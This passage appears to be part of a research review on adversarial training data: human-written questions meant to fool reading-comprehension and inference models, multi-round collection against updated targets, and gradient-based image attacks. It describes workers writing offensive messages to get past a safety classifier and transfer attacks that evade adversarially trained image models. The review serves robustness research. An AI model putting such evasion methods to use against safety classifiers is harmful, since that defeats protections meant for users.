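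On the three *Beat the AI* tests, ELECTRA scored 9.5, 5.9 and 5.8 F1 points higher with the adversarial questions than with standard ones. That contradicts the earlier finding that ELECTRA gained nothing from data aimed at ELECTRA. Its score on SQuAD's development set fell slightly, from 85.7 to 85.0. The larger surprise is in the MRQA collections, where adversarial data came out ahead on all 12:

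| Collection | Source of the questions or texts | Standard (F1) | Adversarial (F1) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | quiz-show clues | 16.5 | 36.6 | 20.1 |
| DROP | Wikipedia, with counting and comparison | 28.1 | 43.4 | 15.3 |
| TextbookQA | science textbooks | 31.3 | 41.1 | 9.8 |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | 58.9 | 65.4 | 6.5 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 55.9 | 62.2 | 6.3 |
| RACE | school English exams | 38.1 | 44.1 | 6.0 |
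| NewsQA | news articles | 51.7 | 57.2 | 5.5 |
| BioASQ | biomedical papers | 61.5 | 66.9 | 5.4 |
| DuoRC | film plots | 50.4 | 55.5 | 5.1 |
| RelationExtraction | facts about people and things | 81.9 | 83.4 | 1.5 |
| HotpotQA | several Wikipedia passages combined | 64.5 | 65.3 | 0.8 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 84.9 | 85.0 | 0.1 |

The average gain is 6.8 points. SearchQA and DROP account for over 40% of it, and the SearchQA gain may be unreliable because SearchQA scores range from 16.5 to 37.4 across the study's 20 conditions with no obvious pattern. The average gain on the other ten collections is 4.7 points. After the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to both training sets, the average score over all 12 collections was 60.1 with adversarial data and 56.1 with standard data.

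Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Bartolo and colleagues checked every question, so faulty ones should be rarer. They also used much less data, and they note that other work has found larger benefits from adversarial questions when training sets are small. Their passages were often longer than 100 words, which gives writers more room to ask hard questions without relying on tricks. However, they report one score for each condition, with no spread across training runs, while Kaushik and colleagues averaged ten runs. Neither study varied these factors separately. The safest reading is that adversarial data can help or hurt on unfamiliar questions, depending on how researchers collect and check it.

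The two studies do agree about success at fooling the target. In *Models in the Loop*, 1.86% of the adversarial questions were valid and fooled the target, or about 37 in a set of 2,000. The rate for ordinary writing was 0.63%, or about 13. The 24 or so extra questions that fooled the target are unlikely to explain gains of this size, so most of the benefit probably comes from questions that the target answered correctly.

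In other conditions of the study, too, fooling the model more often did not produce better training data. In 15 of them, writers trying to fool the model could also use suggestions from a question-generating program. They always succeeded more often than unassisted writers, with rates from 2.25% to 9.53%, but their data always gave a lower MRQA average than the 58.8 from unassisted adversarial writing. In another condition, writers were not trying to fool a model, but the program offered them questions that the target model had failed on. The failure rate was 4.02%, more than twice that of the unassisted adversarial writers, but ELECTRA did worse on all three adversarial tests and on MRQA when trained on this data than when trained on theirs.

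Some assisted conditions did help on the harder adversarial tests. The best one raised the score on the BERT test from 34.2 to 40.3 and on the RoBERTa test from 26.9 to 30.7. Its program was trained on the *Beat the AI* questions, which resemble those tests, and its failure rate of 5.63% was well below the highest. Similarity to the tests seems to explain these gains better than the number of failures does.

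Collecting adversarial attempts also takes much less time than requiring each one to produce a verified failure. The median adversarial question took 61.5 seconds to write, compared with 57.2 for a standard one. A verified failure took a median of 4,863 seconds, or about 81 minutes. At those rates, 2,000 attempts take about 34 hours and 2,000 verified failures take about 2,700 hours.

### Hard training data in newer models

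The trade-off between difficult and ordinary questions persists in large models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the examples in six data sets by how thousands of language models had answered them. Neither training on only hard examples nor training on only easy ones gave consistent improvements across the whole range of difficulty. The ranking pools many models' results, so it measures general difficulty rather than weaknesses particular to one model.

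*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports a sharper version of the pattern in a model that processes images and text. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only the hard part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raised its accuracy on the familiar test by 7.08% but lowered it by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Training on examples of medium difficulty improved accuracy on the familiar test and kept or slightly improved it on ImageNet-R. A set made up only of a model's failures is also a set of hard examples, although the examples here didn't come from writers probing a model.

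*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that rank search results or score language models' answers. It finds that adversarial training can make these models more robust without reducing their ordinary effectiveness. But the protection often transferred poorly between attacks that insert content into a text and attacks that alter its words. For rerankers, which reorder search results, stronger training against one type of attack sometimes went with weaker resistance to the other.

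## Repeated rounds of writing against an improving model

Writers in the randomised study faced the same two target models throughout. If a target can't count, writers can keep asking it counting questions for the whole project. But if the researchers retrain the model on those questions and put it back online, counting questions should stop fooling it, and the writers have to find another weakness. *Dynabench* (2021), which presents an online platform for this kind of collection, proposes that each round start from the best model available at the time.

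Over months of repeated rounds against one model family, writers may produce examples specific to its quirks, which would make the data less useful for other families. Or they may run out of easy tricks and cover more of the task, which should help any model.

### Three rounds of offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of this loop in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, using a classifier that labels chat messages as safe or offensive. They first trained the base version of BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers tried to write messages they considered offensive but the model marked as safe. They could earn up to five points in a session, with two tries for each point. After every round, the researchers retrained the model on all the messages collected so far. In rounds 2 and 3, a message had to get past both the original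 model and the newest version. Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages, and a comparison group wrote 3,000 without trying to fool a model.

The average score fell from 4.56 points in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. In the last round, 65% of the messages that workers tried fooled the original model but not the newest one, and 18% fooled both. About 18% of the messages in the comparison group contained profanity, compared with 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the comparison group's messages and 9.8% of those in round 3.

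Ordinary data could fix many of the early weaknesses but few of the later ones. A model trained on the 3,000 ordinary messages scored 68.6 F1 on round 1's test, close to the 71.8 of a model trained on the first 1,000 adversarial messages. On round 3's test, the model trained on ordinary messages scored 13.7, while the model trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 59.9. The adversarially trained model did worse than the ordinary one on ordinary offensive messages (83.7 against 88.0) and on the original Wikipedia comments (78.0 against 82.1).

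The retrained models also made some new mistakes. Every offensive message in round 3's test had fooled the version trained on rounds 1 and 2, but the version trained on round 1 alone caught some of them and scored 32.1. Three rounds had taught the final model to handle single messages, but when Dinan and colleagues let workers reply within a conversation, where context can make a harmless phrase cruel, the workers' average score against it went back up to 2.89.

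### A target that changes family between rounds

Every target in that project was a BERT model. Nie and colleagues switched from BERT to RoBERTa partway through *Adversarial NLI*, so their results are better evidence about transfer between families. The round 1 target was BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For round 2 they used RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus round 1's examples and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset they had converted to natural language inference. They trained several copies with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. Round 3 used RoBERTa models that were also trained on round 2's examples. The earlier rounds took their contexts only from Wikipedia, and round 3 added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

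Writers found each new model harder to fool. Confirmed failures made up 18.3% of the examples in round 1, 8.1% in round 2 and 8.6% in round 3, or 6.9% on round 3's Wikipedia contexts alone. The average number of attempts per context rose from 3.4 in round 1 to 6.4 in the later rounds.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had a linguist classify all 3,200 development examples by the kind of reasoning they require, to find out which weaknesses the writers were using. The share that depends on numbers, such as dates and ages, fell from 40.8% in round 1 to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. The share that depends on basic inferences, such as negation and comparison, rose from 31.4% to 41.2% and then 50.2%.

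The fall in numerical examples may come from a change in the contexts rather than a repaired weakness. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 73% of round 2's contexts and 42% of round 3's, a drop nearly as steep as the one in numerical examples. Between rounds 1 and 2, when the contexts all came from Wikipedia, the share of numerical examples hardly changed, even though the new target had trained on round 1. The increase in basic inferences is better evidence that the writers changed tactics, since it began before the contexts changed.

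A separate test does suggest the training improved numerical reasoning. On a set of numerical problems that other researchers generated with a program, RoBERTa scored 62.1% without the adversarial data and 80.6% with all three rounds of it.

### RoBERTa on the questions aimed at it

After the last round, Nie and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same mixture of SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the data from all three adversarial rounds. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

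| Trained model | Round 1 (aimed at BERT) | Round 2 (aimed at RoBERTa) | Round 3 (aimed at RoBERTa) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 16.4 points on the round aimed at BERT, but by only 0.6 and 0.9 points on the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa. XLNet, which was never a target, beats RoBERTa on both of those rounds. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers found examples RoBERTa generally struggles with, and that more examples alone can't fix the problem. They suggest that the three models have different weaknesses, possibly because they were pretrained on different text.

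Part of this conclusion is well supported. The RoBERTa models targeted in round 2 answered only 19.3% of that round's test questions correctly, even though each question had to fool only one of them. That is well below chance, so most of the failures must recur across models trained with different random seeds.

The comparison with XLNet best shows how much being the target hurt RoBERTa's results in rounds 2 and 3, because round 1 targeted neither model. RoBERTa leads XLNet by 6.2 points on round 1 but trails it by 1.8 on round 2 and 3.9 on round 3, a swing of 8 to 10 points. If MNLI is the neutral test instead, RoBERTa's lead is 1.4 points and the swing is 3 to 5. Comparing RoBERTa with BERT exaggerates the effect, because BERT was the target in round 1. XLNet's lead over BERT also shrinks, from 10.2 points on round 1 to 2.4 on round 2, which RoBERTa's weaknesses can't explain.

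But these results don't rule out fixing the weaknesses with more examples. The tests for rounds 2 and 3 contain only questions that a RoBERTa model got wrong, and leave out those it got right but other models would have missed. This selection would lower RoBERTa's score relative to other models even if further training could easily remove each of its errors. Phang and colleagues found the same penalty when no people wrote the questions.

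Nie and colleagues also base the claim on an uneven comparison. They compare BERT and XLNet models trained on all three rounds with the RoBERTa target of round 3, which was trained on only two. In the table, where all three models have the same training, RoBERTa scores about the same as BERT. The small differences mean little, because with 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points. When Nie and colleagues left FEVER out of BERT's training, BERT's score on round 3 rose from 43.5 to 46.1, higher than RoBERTa's.

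The questions were also hard for models they were not written to fool. Williams and colleagues note that in 2020 GPT-3, a much larger language model with a different design, did little better than chance on the data set.

### What each round did for each family

Comparing scores between rounds shows more directly whether the extra examples helped. Each row below adds one round of data to the row above. BERT started from SNLI and MNLI, and RoBERTa from SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. An asterisk marks a model scored on questions written to fool it, which guarantees a low score.

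| Trained model | Adversarial data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT | round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT | rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT | all three | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa | none | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa | round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa | rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* |
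| RoBERTa | all three | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa starts 4.7 points behind BERT on the round 2 test and 6.4 points behind on the round 3 test. Training on all three rounds reduces these gaps to 0.1 and 1.7 points. RoBERTa still trails, though one might have expected it to lead, since it scores 5 points higher than BERT on MNLI.

Data aimed at either model also helps the other. The round 1 data, aimed at BERT, raises RoBERTa's score on the round 1 test by 14.7 points. The round 2 data, aimed at RoBERTa, raises BERT's score by 13.1 points on the round 1 test and 12.6 on the round 2 test.

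A fair comparison of BERT and RoBERTa needs data aimed at one of them and a test on which neither has a guaranteed low score. Round 3's data, which was aimed at RoBERTa, and round 2's test meet both conditions. Adding that data raises RoBERTa's score on the test by 4.6 points and BERT's by 3.8. On the round 1 test, the same data adds 2.6 points for RoBERTa and nothing for BERT. But round 2's data, also aimed at RoBERTa, adds only 2.5 points for RoBERTa on the round 1 test, far less than for BERT, which had more room to improve. These results don't show a consistent benefit from matching the data to the model. We also can't calculate how much more a model gains from data aimed at itself, because the rounds differ in size, contexts and the training of the target. Nie and colleagues note that their method would work with a more varied group of target models. Running BERT and RoBERTa side by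 side in each round would have separated the effect of the family from the effect of the round.

Data from earlier rounds helped little on later tests. On the round 3 test, round 1's data raises BERT's score by only half a point, round 2's data adds another 4.1 points, and round 3's data adds 12.7. Round 3's larger gain probably comes partly from its new kinds of text and its larger training set, which has about 100,000 examples, compared with 45,000 in round 2 and 17,000 in round 1.

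Adversarial examples still helped when the total amount of training data stayed the same. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal number of adversarial examples, and accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on the round 1 development set, from 26.1% to 42.9% on round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on round 3. SNLI and MNLI scores changed by no more than half a point. Some of the improvement may come from learning the habits of particular writers. On questions from writers whose work was kept out of the training data, the three models trained on the full mixture scored 3 to 5 points lower than on the whole test set.

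### Checked failures and unchecked attempts

Nie and colleagues also compared equal amounts of two kinds of training example from their own collection: failures of the target that checkers had confirmed, and examples that had not been checked. Only examples that fooled the target were checked. The confirmed failures were much better training data, and in later rounds the model trained on unchecked examples scored at chance. The randomised study found the reverse: questions that had fooled the model usually made worse training data than a random sample of attempts.

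Checking explains part of the conflict. In *Adversarial NLI*, checkers left 38% of the apparent failures unconfirmed in round 1 and 51% in rounds 2 and 3. Some of the rejected examples were probably valid, but without checking, the failures from the later rounds would still have included many bad labels. Kaushik and colleagues had workers check only about a fifth of their questions, so more faulty examples probably remained in their set of failures. Checking also seems to keep faulty examples from becoming more common as the target models improve. The linguist who classified the development examples disagreed with the label on 3.3% of them in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3.

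The two studies also compared the failures with different kinds of data. The random sample in the randomised study contained many questions that had fooled the model, whereas the target had labelled the unchecked examples in *Adversarial NLI* as the writer intended. Training a model only on those examples gives it many cases where the target's habits lead to the right answer and none where they fail, which is about as unhelpful as training data could be for a test made up only of the target's failures.

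Which data works better also depends on the test. In the randomised study, RoBERTa trained on the failures did slightly better on held-out failures than RoBERTa trained on the random sample, but worse on the outside tests. Checked failures are probably the best data for a test made of failures, and a broader mixture is safer for anything else. Neither study tested this directly by comparing checked failures with equally well-checked attempts on an ordinary test.

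### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds may be too few to show what repeated collection can do. Wallace and colleagues made the task smaller so that they could run more rounds. They collected hypotheses about only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and used two labels (entailed or not entailed) instead of the usual three. The target was a large RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER.

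The researchers ran three methods at the same time of day for 20 rounds, with about 100 to 120 workers for each. In the first, workers wrote without a model. In the second, they wrote against the original RoBERTa in every round. In the third, they wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data it had helped to collect. Workers wrote ten hypotheses at a time about one paragraph, and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the model and passed a check by other workers. At least three people checked each example, and the researchers kept it if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. The final sets include the examples that the model got right.

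Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses. The number that passed the check was 7,684 in the standard set, 7,102 in the fixed-target set and 6,911 in the updated-target set. Workers fooled the fixed target at about the same rate throughout the 20 rounds, while their rate against the updated target fell.

For the non-adversarial test, three of the researchers and five outside experts wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs, aiming for variety and difficulty but with no model to fool. The researchers removed 21 that other people found unclear. People got 93.2% of the rest right.

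RoBERTa did best with standard data for the first four rounds, but its accuracy with that data then levelled off while the adversarial sets continued to help. After 20 rounds, training on the updated-target set gave 26% fewer errors than the standard set, even though the standard set was about 11% larger. The best model reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies roughly 79% for standard data. Accuracy with the fixed-target set was between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

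This supports the idea that a single round can be too few to show a benefit. But in this design the number of examples rises with the number of rounds, so a single very large round against a fixed target might also eventually overtake standard data, as the fixed-target set did here.

Updating the target adds something beyond that, and the texts themselves suggest why. Wallace and colleagues cut the three sets to the same size and compared them:

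| Measure | Standard | Fixed target | Updated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

When the target model stays fixed, the examples are at least as similar to one another as those in the standard set, as we would expect if workers reuse a trick for as long as it works. Examples written against a model that is updated between rounds are the most varied of the three sets, and their sentences become more complex from round to round. Both adversarial sets contain fewer clues that let a model guess the label without reading the passage. None of these properties is specific to RoBERTa, so they should be useful to other models too.

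### The test on ALBERT

Wallace and colleagues checked this by training the largest version of ALBERT on each set. Before it was trained on any of the new data, ALBERT got 69.1% of the expert test right.

| Trained model | Standard | Fixed target | Updated target | Reduction in errors, updated target against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | about 79% | in between | 84.4% | 26% |
| ALBERT | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 16% |

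The three sets rank in the same order for both models. ALBERT gains more from data written against RoBERTa than from standard data, and it gains the most from data written against an updated RoBERTa. But most of ALBERT's improvement doesn't depend on writing data against a model, since standard data alone adds 14 of the 16.7 points that ALBERT gains from the set written against the updated RoBERTa.

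Switching from standard to updated-target data raises RoBERTa's score by about 5.5 points and ALBERT's by 2.7. The 2.8-point difference may reflect an extra benefit to RoBERTa, since all the adversarial data was aimed at it. Wallace and colleagues report that the gap between updated-target and fixed-target data is also smaller for ALBERT, which is consistent with this explanation. Updating the target kept the data aimed at RoBERTa's remaining errors from round to round, and ALBERT's remaining errors may have been different.

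ALBERT's higher starting point could produce the same pattern. With standard data it already scores about 4 points higher than RoBERTa, so it has fewer errors left to fix, and those are probably harder. Measuring the percentage of errors removed, instead of points gained, accounts for some of this, but the reduction is still 16% for ALBERT and 26% for RoBERTa. The difference is proportionally smaller, but still present, in the share of the distance to human accuracy that each model covers when trained on updated-target data instead, which is about 38% for RoBERTa and 27% for ALBERT.

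The difference is also small in absolute terms. If ALBERT had made 26% fewer errors, like RoBERTa, it would have scored 87.5% instead of 85.8%, or about 17 more correct answers out of 979. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points.

This experiment can't show which of the two explanations is right, because it has no data aimed at ALBERT. It's also possible that RoBERTa learns more than ALBERT from hard examples of any kind. Running another 20 rounds against ALBERT and then training both models on both datasets would settle the question.

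Even if the whole 2.8 points came from such a match, ALBERT would still get about half of RoBERTa's benefit measured in points, or three-fifths measured as a reduction in errors. That is a fair amount of transfer after 20 rounds aimed at one family, and it is evidence against the worry that long projects produce data that only reflects the target's quirks. However, ALBERT is fairly similar to RoBERTa, and a less similar model might have gained less.

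### Other passages and other tests

The benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. Wallace and colleagues tested the final RoBERTa models on part of MNLI and on HANS, a test that catches models that treat a hypothesis as true because it repeats words from the context. All three models did about as well as the original RoBERTa, which had seen none of the new data. The HANS result is more surprising because examples that repeat nearly all their words from the passage are less often entailed in the updated-target set than in the standard set (47% compared with 54%), so training on the updated-target set should encourage this shortcut less.

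Training on the adversarial data didn't lower these scores either, unlike in the randomised study, where BERT did worse on most of the unfamiliar collections. Wallace and colleagues started from a model already trained on several large standard data sets, which probably helped it keep its general ability.

Ten paragraphs may be too few for a model to learn anything general. The updated-target set has about 690 examples for each paragraph, while *Adversarial NLI* has about 15 training examples for each context. Matching that density across every context in *Adversarial NLI* would take more than seven million examples. Wallace and colleagues hoped their small experiment would show what a very large one could achieve, but nobody has tested whether the same advantage appears when 20 rounds cover thousands of passages.

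*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes another multi-round project, but one with no target model, which helps show what the rounds themselves contribute. The project collected natural language inference data in five weekly rounds of 3,500 examples each. After each round, linguists looked for gaps and giveaway words in the data, then banned certain words and paid small bonuses for harder kinds of sentence, such as a hypothesis that shares no content words with its context. A control group wrote without this guidance.

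The guided examples became harder. By the fifth round, a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI got 87% of the control group's examples right, compared with 82% of the guided ones, or 84% when workers could also chat with the linguists. But training on the guided data gave no clear improvement on MNLI's test from other genres or on *Adversarial NLI*. Some scores on HANS improved after the linguists introduced exercises about repeated words. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the method fixes the weaknesses it targets but has no broader benefit. Results on new passages look much the same with or without a target model in the loop. Repeated rounds make the data harder, but this doesn't automatically improve performance elsewhere.

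### When to stop

Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on their validation data was starting to level off. Shirali and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees little progress after the first three rounds in the worst case, ran simulations to see whether such stalling is common. They used pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and sentence pairs from SNLI. They kept only the examples a base model classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then trained a series of classifiers, each time giving more weight to the examples earlier ones had got wrong, and combined their predictions by vote.

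The vote never reached zero error in any of the 100 runs on the pictures or the 50 on the sentences, however long the series continued, and runs that were going badly tended to stay bad. The simulations had no writers searching for new kinds of example, and that search probably produced much of the benefit in the 20-round study. The simulations do show that a model can keep failing on a fixed set of examples even when it gets exact feedback on its errors in every round.

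The theory also suggests that researchers could use the rounds better by running three projects of three rounds each, taking a vote within each project, and starting each new project from the failures of the earlier votes. If the starting data is representative and the labels are clean, the final error is on the order of ε³, compared with ε² for a single project. Nine rounds are feasible, since Wallace and colleagues completed one in about a day, but researchers would have to keep nine models and combine their answers.

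Price is the other limit, as an adversarial example took longer to write and check and so cost Wallace and colleagues about twice as much as a standard one. They still consider adversarial examples the better purchase, because extra standard examples soon stopped helping. That applies to a large project that trains RoBERTa, but in the first four rounds standard data was both cheaper and better. The case is less certain for a different model family. ALBERT gained 2.7 points from data at double the price, but they trained it only on all 20 rounds together, so we don't know how many rounds the adversarial data would need to overtake the standard data.

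## Training on machine-generated adversarial examples

A round of human writing and retraining took Wallace and colleagues about a day. A program can attack a model and retrain it in a fraction of a second, so every batch of training data can target the model's current weaknesses. If self-adversarial data has a special value, that value should be largest when the examples are machine-generated.

### The min-max formula

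Most of this work uses images, because a program can alter every pixel slightly without changing what a person sees. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the usual formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, x is a picture, y is its label and δ is the change to the picture. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The condition on δ limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The inner part is a search for the most damaging small change, and the outer part is a search for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change.

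A training step goes as follows:

1. The program works out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the current model's loss.
2. It moves every value a small distance α in that direction, then cuts back any total change larger than ε. It usually repeats this several times.
3. It adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

The next step starts from the new parameters, so the program has to compute new attacks. Awad and colleagues trained with ε = 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 stays between 118 and 122. Such small changes can still raise the loss substantially, because a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and, to a first approximation, the effects of changing them add up.

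These examples match the model's weaknesses more closely than any human-written data set does, because they target the same copy of the model that is being trained. Even weaknesses that arose by chance in one training run are therefore worth correcting.

The method depends on the quality of the attack. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, prove this for a variant in which the attacker pays a penalty for moving the data instead of facing a fixed limit. If F is the loss under the strongest possible attack, minus the penalty, then after H training steps

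F(trained model) − F(best model) ≤ C/√H + average shortfall of the attacks

where C is a constant and the shortfall is how far each attack falls below the strongest one. More training shrinks the first term but not the second. The proof assumes a simpler loss function than a neural network has, though the researchers expect something similar to hold near a local minimum.

They also show that the standard attack is generally weaker than it could be, because it moves each input separately. For example, two neighbouring inputs can cross paths, with the left one moving to a point of high loss on the right and the right one moving to a point of high loss on the left. Swapping their destinations would cause the same loss with less movement.

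### How a model can weaken its own attacker

Attacks with many steps are slow, so researchers working with large image collections often used a single large step. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that training this way can fail badly.

A single-step attack relies on the slope of the loss at the original picture. Training can defeat the attack as intended, by making the model's predictions stable around that picture. But it can also defeat the attack by bending the loss surface very close to the picture, so that the slope points in a useless direction. The attacks generated during training are then harmless and the training loss is low, but the model is still easy to fool.

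To check for this, the researchers made a small random change to each picture before computing the slope. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 ImageNet pictures that Inception v3, an image classifier, got wrong when the attacks were computed on Inception v3 itself.

| Attack | Standard training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| A random step, then one step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
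| Two steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

Adversarial training seems to work very well against the one-step attack, but most of the benefit disappears when the attack starts with a random step. A random first step did even more damage to the adversarially trained model than a computed one, meaning that the model's gradients had become worse than random directions for finding an attack.

Attacks computed on other models support the same conclusion. The most effective of these, which needed no access to the adversarially trained model, made it misclassify 40.8% of the pictures, compared with 26.6% for the one-step attack that used the model's own gradients.

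Human-written data doesn't have this problem. Training can change the gradients that a program uses to find adversarial examples, but a person looking for a hard question doesn't use gradients.

### Borrowing attacks from fixed models

To address this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the attacks from models that don't change during training. For each batch, the program picks either the current model or one of two or three fixed models, computes one-step attacks on it and replaces half of the batch with the results. They tested the method with attacks computed on three other models not used in training. All figures are error rates in percent, and the last column gives the worst result over all the transferred attacks.

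| Trained model | Source of training attacks | Ordinary pictures | One-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | none | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3 | itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3 | itself and two fixed models | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | itself and three fixed models | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | none | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
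| Inception ResNet v2 | itself | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | itself and two fixed models | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Compared with self-adversarial data, borrowed attacks lowered the error under transferred attacks by about 7 points for both models and slightly raised the error on ordinary pictures. In each case, one of the fixed models had the same architecture as the trained model, so not all the borrowed attacks came from another family. Adding a third fixed model with a different architecture improved the result by only 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that variety helps a little and that the main benefit comes from separating the attacks from the model in training. The experiment therefore shows that training on attacks from fixed models works better than training on attacks the model can learn to weaken, but it doesn't show that other families' weaknesses make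 better training data.

The method did well at first. An Inception ResNet v2 model trained with it came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy under attack compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Most entries in the final round built on that model. It gave little protection against multi-step attacks computed directly on it, but nobody had access to it in the opening round.

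Later attacks succeeded without that access, and they were more effective when computed on several models at once. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), the best attack computed on a single model fooled the Inception ResNet v2 version of the defence only 19.0% of the time. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports that attacks computed on several models fooled adversarially trained models about 60% of the time, although the attackers could also use other adversarially trained models as sources.

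Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) needed only undefended models to build their attack in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They noticed that defended models base their decisions on different regions of a picture, so an attack fitted closely to an undefended model's regions tends to fail against them. Their attack averages the slopes over slightly shifted copies of the picture, which makes it less dependent on exact positions. The table shows how often, in percent, two attacks fooled the three models that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on attacks made against other models.

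| Attack | Source | Inception v3, two fixed models | Inception v3, three fixed models | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Inception v3 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Strongest new attack | Inception v3 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 37.4 |
| One step | four undefended models | 27.5 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Strongest new attack | four undefended models | 84.8 | 82.7 | 78.0 |

All three models had trained on attacks from an undefended Inception v3, so the first two rows compare two attacks from a source the models had already seen. The new attack still succeeded at least three times as often. The defended models had learned to resist one-step attacks, but much of that resistance didn't extend to a better method, even when the attacks came from the same architecture.

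*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports an average success rate above 98.6% over seven models. Four of these were the source models, so even if the attack fooled those four every time, it must have fooled the three defended models more than 96% of the time on average. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which reviews such attacks, confirms that combining source models remains effective.

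### Transfer of attacks and transfer of robustness

An attack transfers if a change computed on model A also fools model B. This means the models share errors, but, as with written questions, it doesn't show that training on the attacks will help. Robustness transfers if training a model on attacks from some models also protects it against attacks from others.

Awad and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between image classifiers with and without adversarial training. They computed attacks on four small models of each kind and tried them on eight larger models of each kind, using 2,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the attacked models' average accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

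| Source of the attack | Standard model attacked | Adversarially trained model attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained model | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Attacks from adversarially trained models transferred better to both kinds of model. The researchers think this is because adversarially trained models rely more on an object's shape and less on its texture. In a picture of an ostrich, for example, one such model used the head, body and legs, while its standard counterpart used the feathers and the background. Many models use shape, so an attack that disrupts it works on many of them.

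These results are mixed on whether robustness transfers. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 15 points against attacks from a standard model but lowered it by 13 points against attacks from another adversarially trained model.

These attacks changed pixel values by up to 16, eight times the limit in training. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of only 5, the adversarially trained models classified between 3% and 13% of pictures correctly, so they had little protection left to transfer. The results might differ for attacks within the training limit.

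Tramèr and colleagues had found the opposite: attacks computed on their adversarially trained models transferred less well than attacks computed on standard ones, probably because one-step training had made the models' gradients less useful for computing attacks. Awad and colleagues used a method that updates the attack repeatedly on each batch, and their models kept some real resistance to multi-step attacks. A robust model may therefore be a good source of training data for other models if its robustness is genuine, but Awad and colleagues didn't train any model on the transferred attacks.

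Architecture also affects how well attacks transfer. Attacks transferred well between a small and a large version of the same design, such as two DenseNets or two vision transformers, even without adversarial training.

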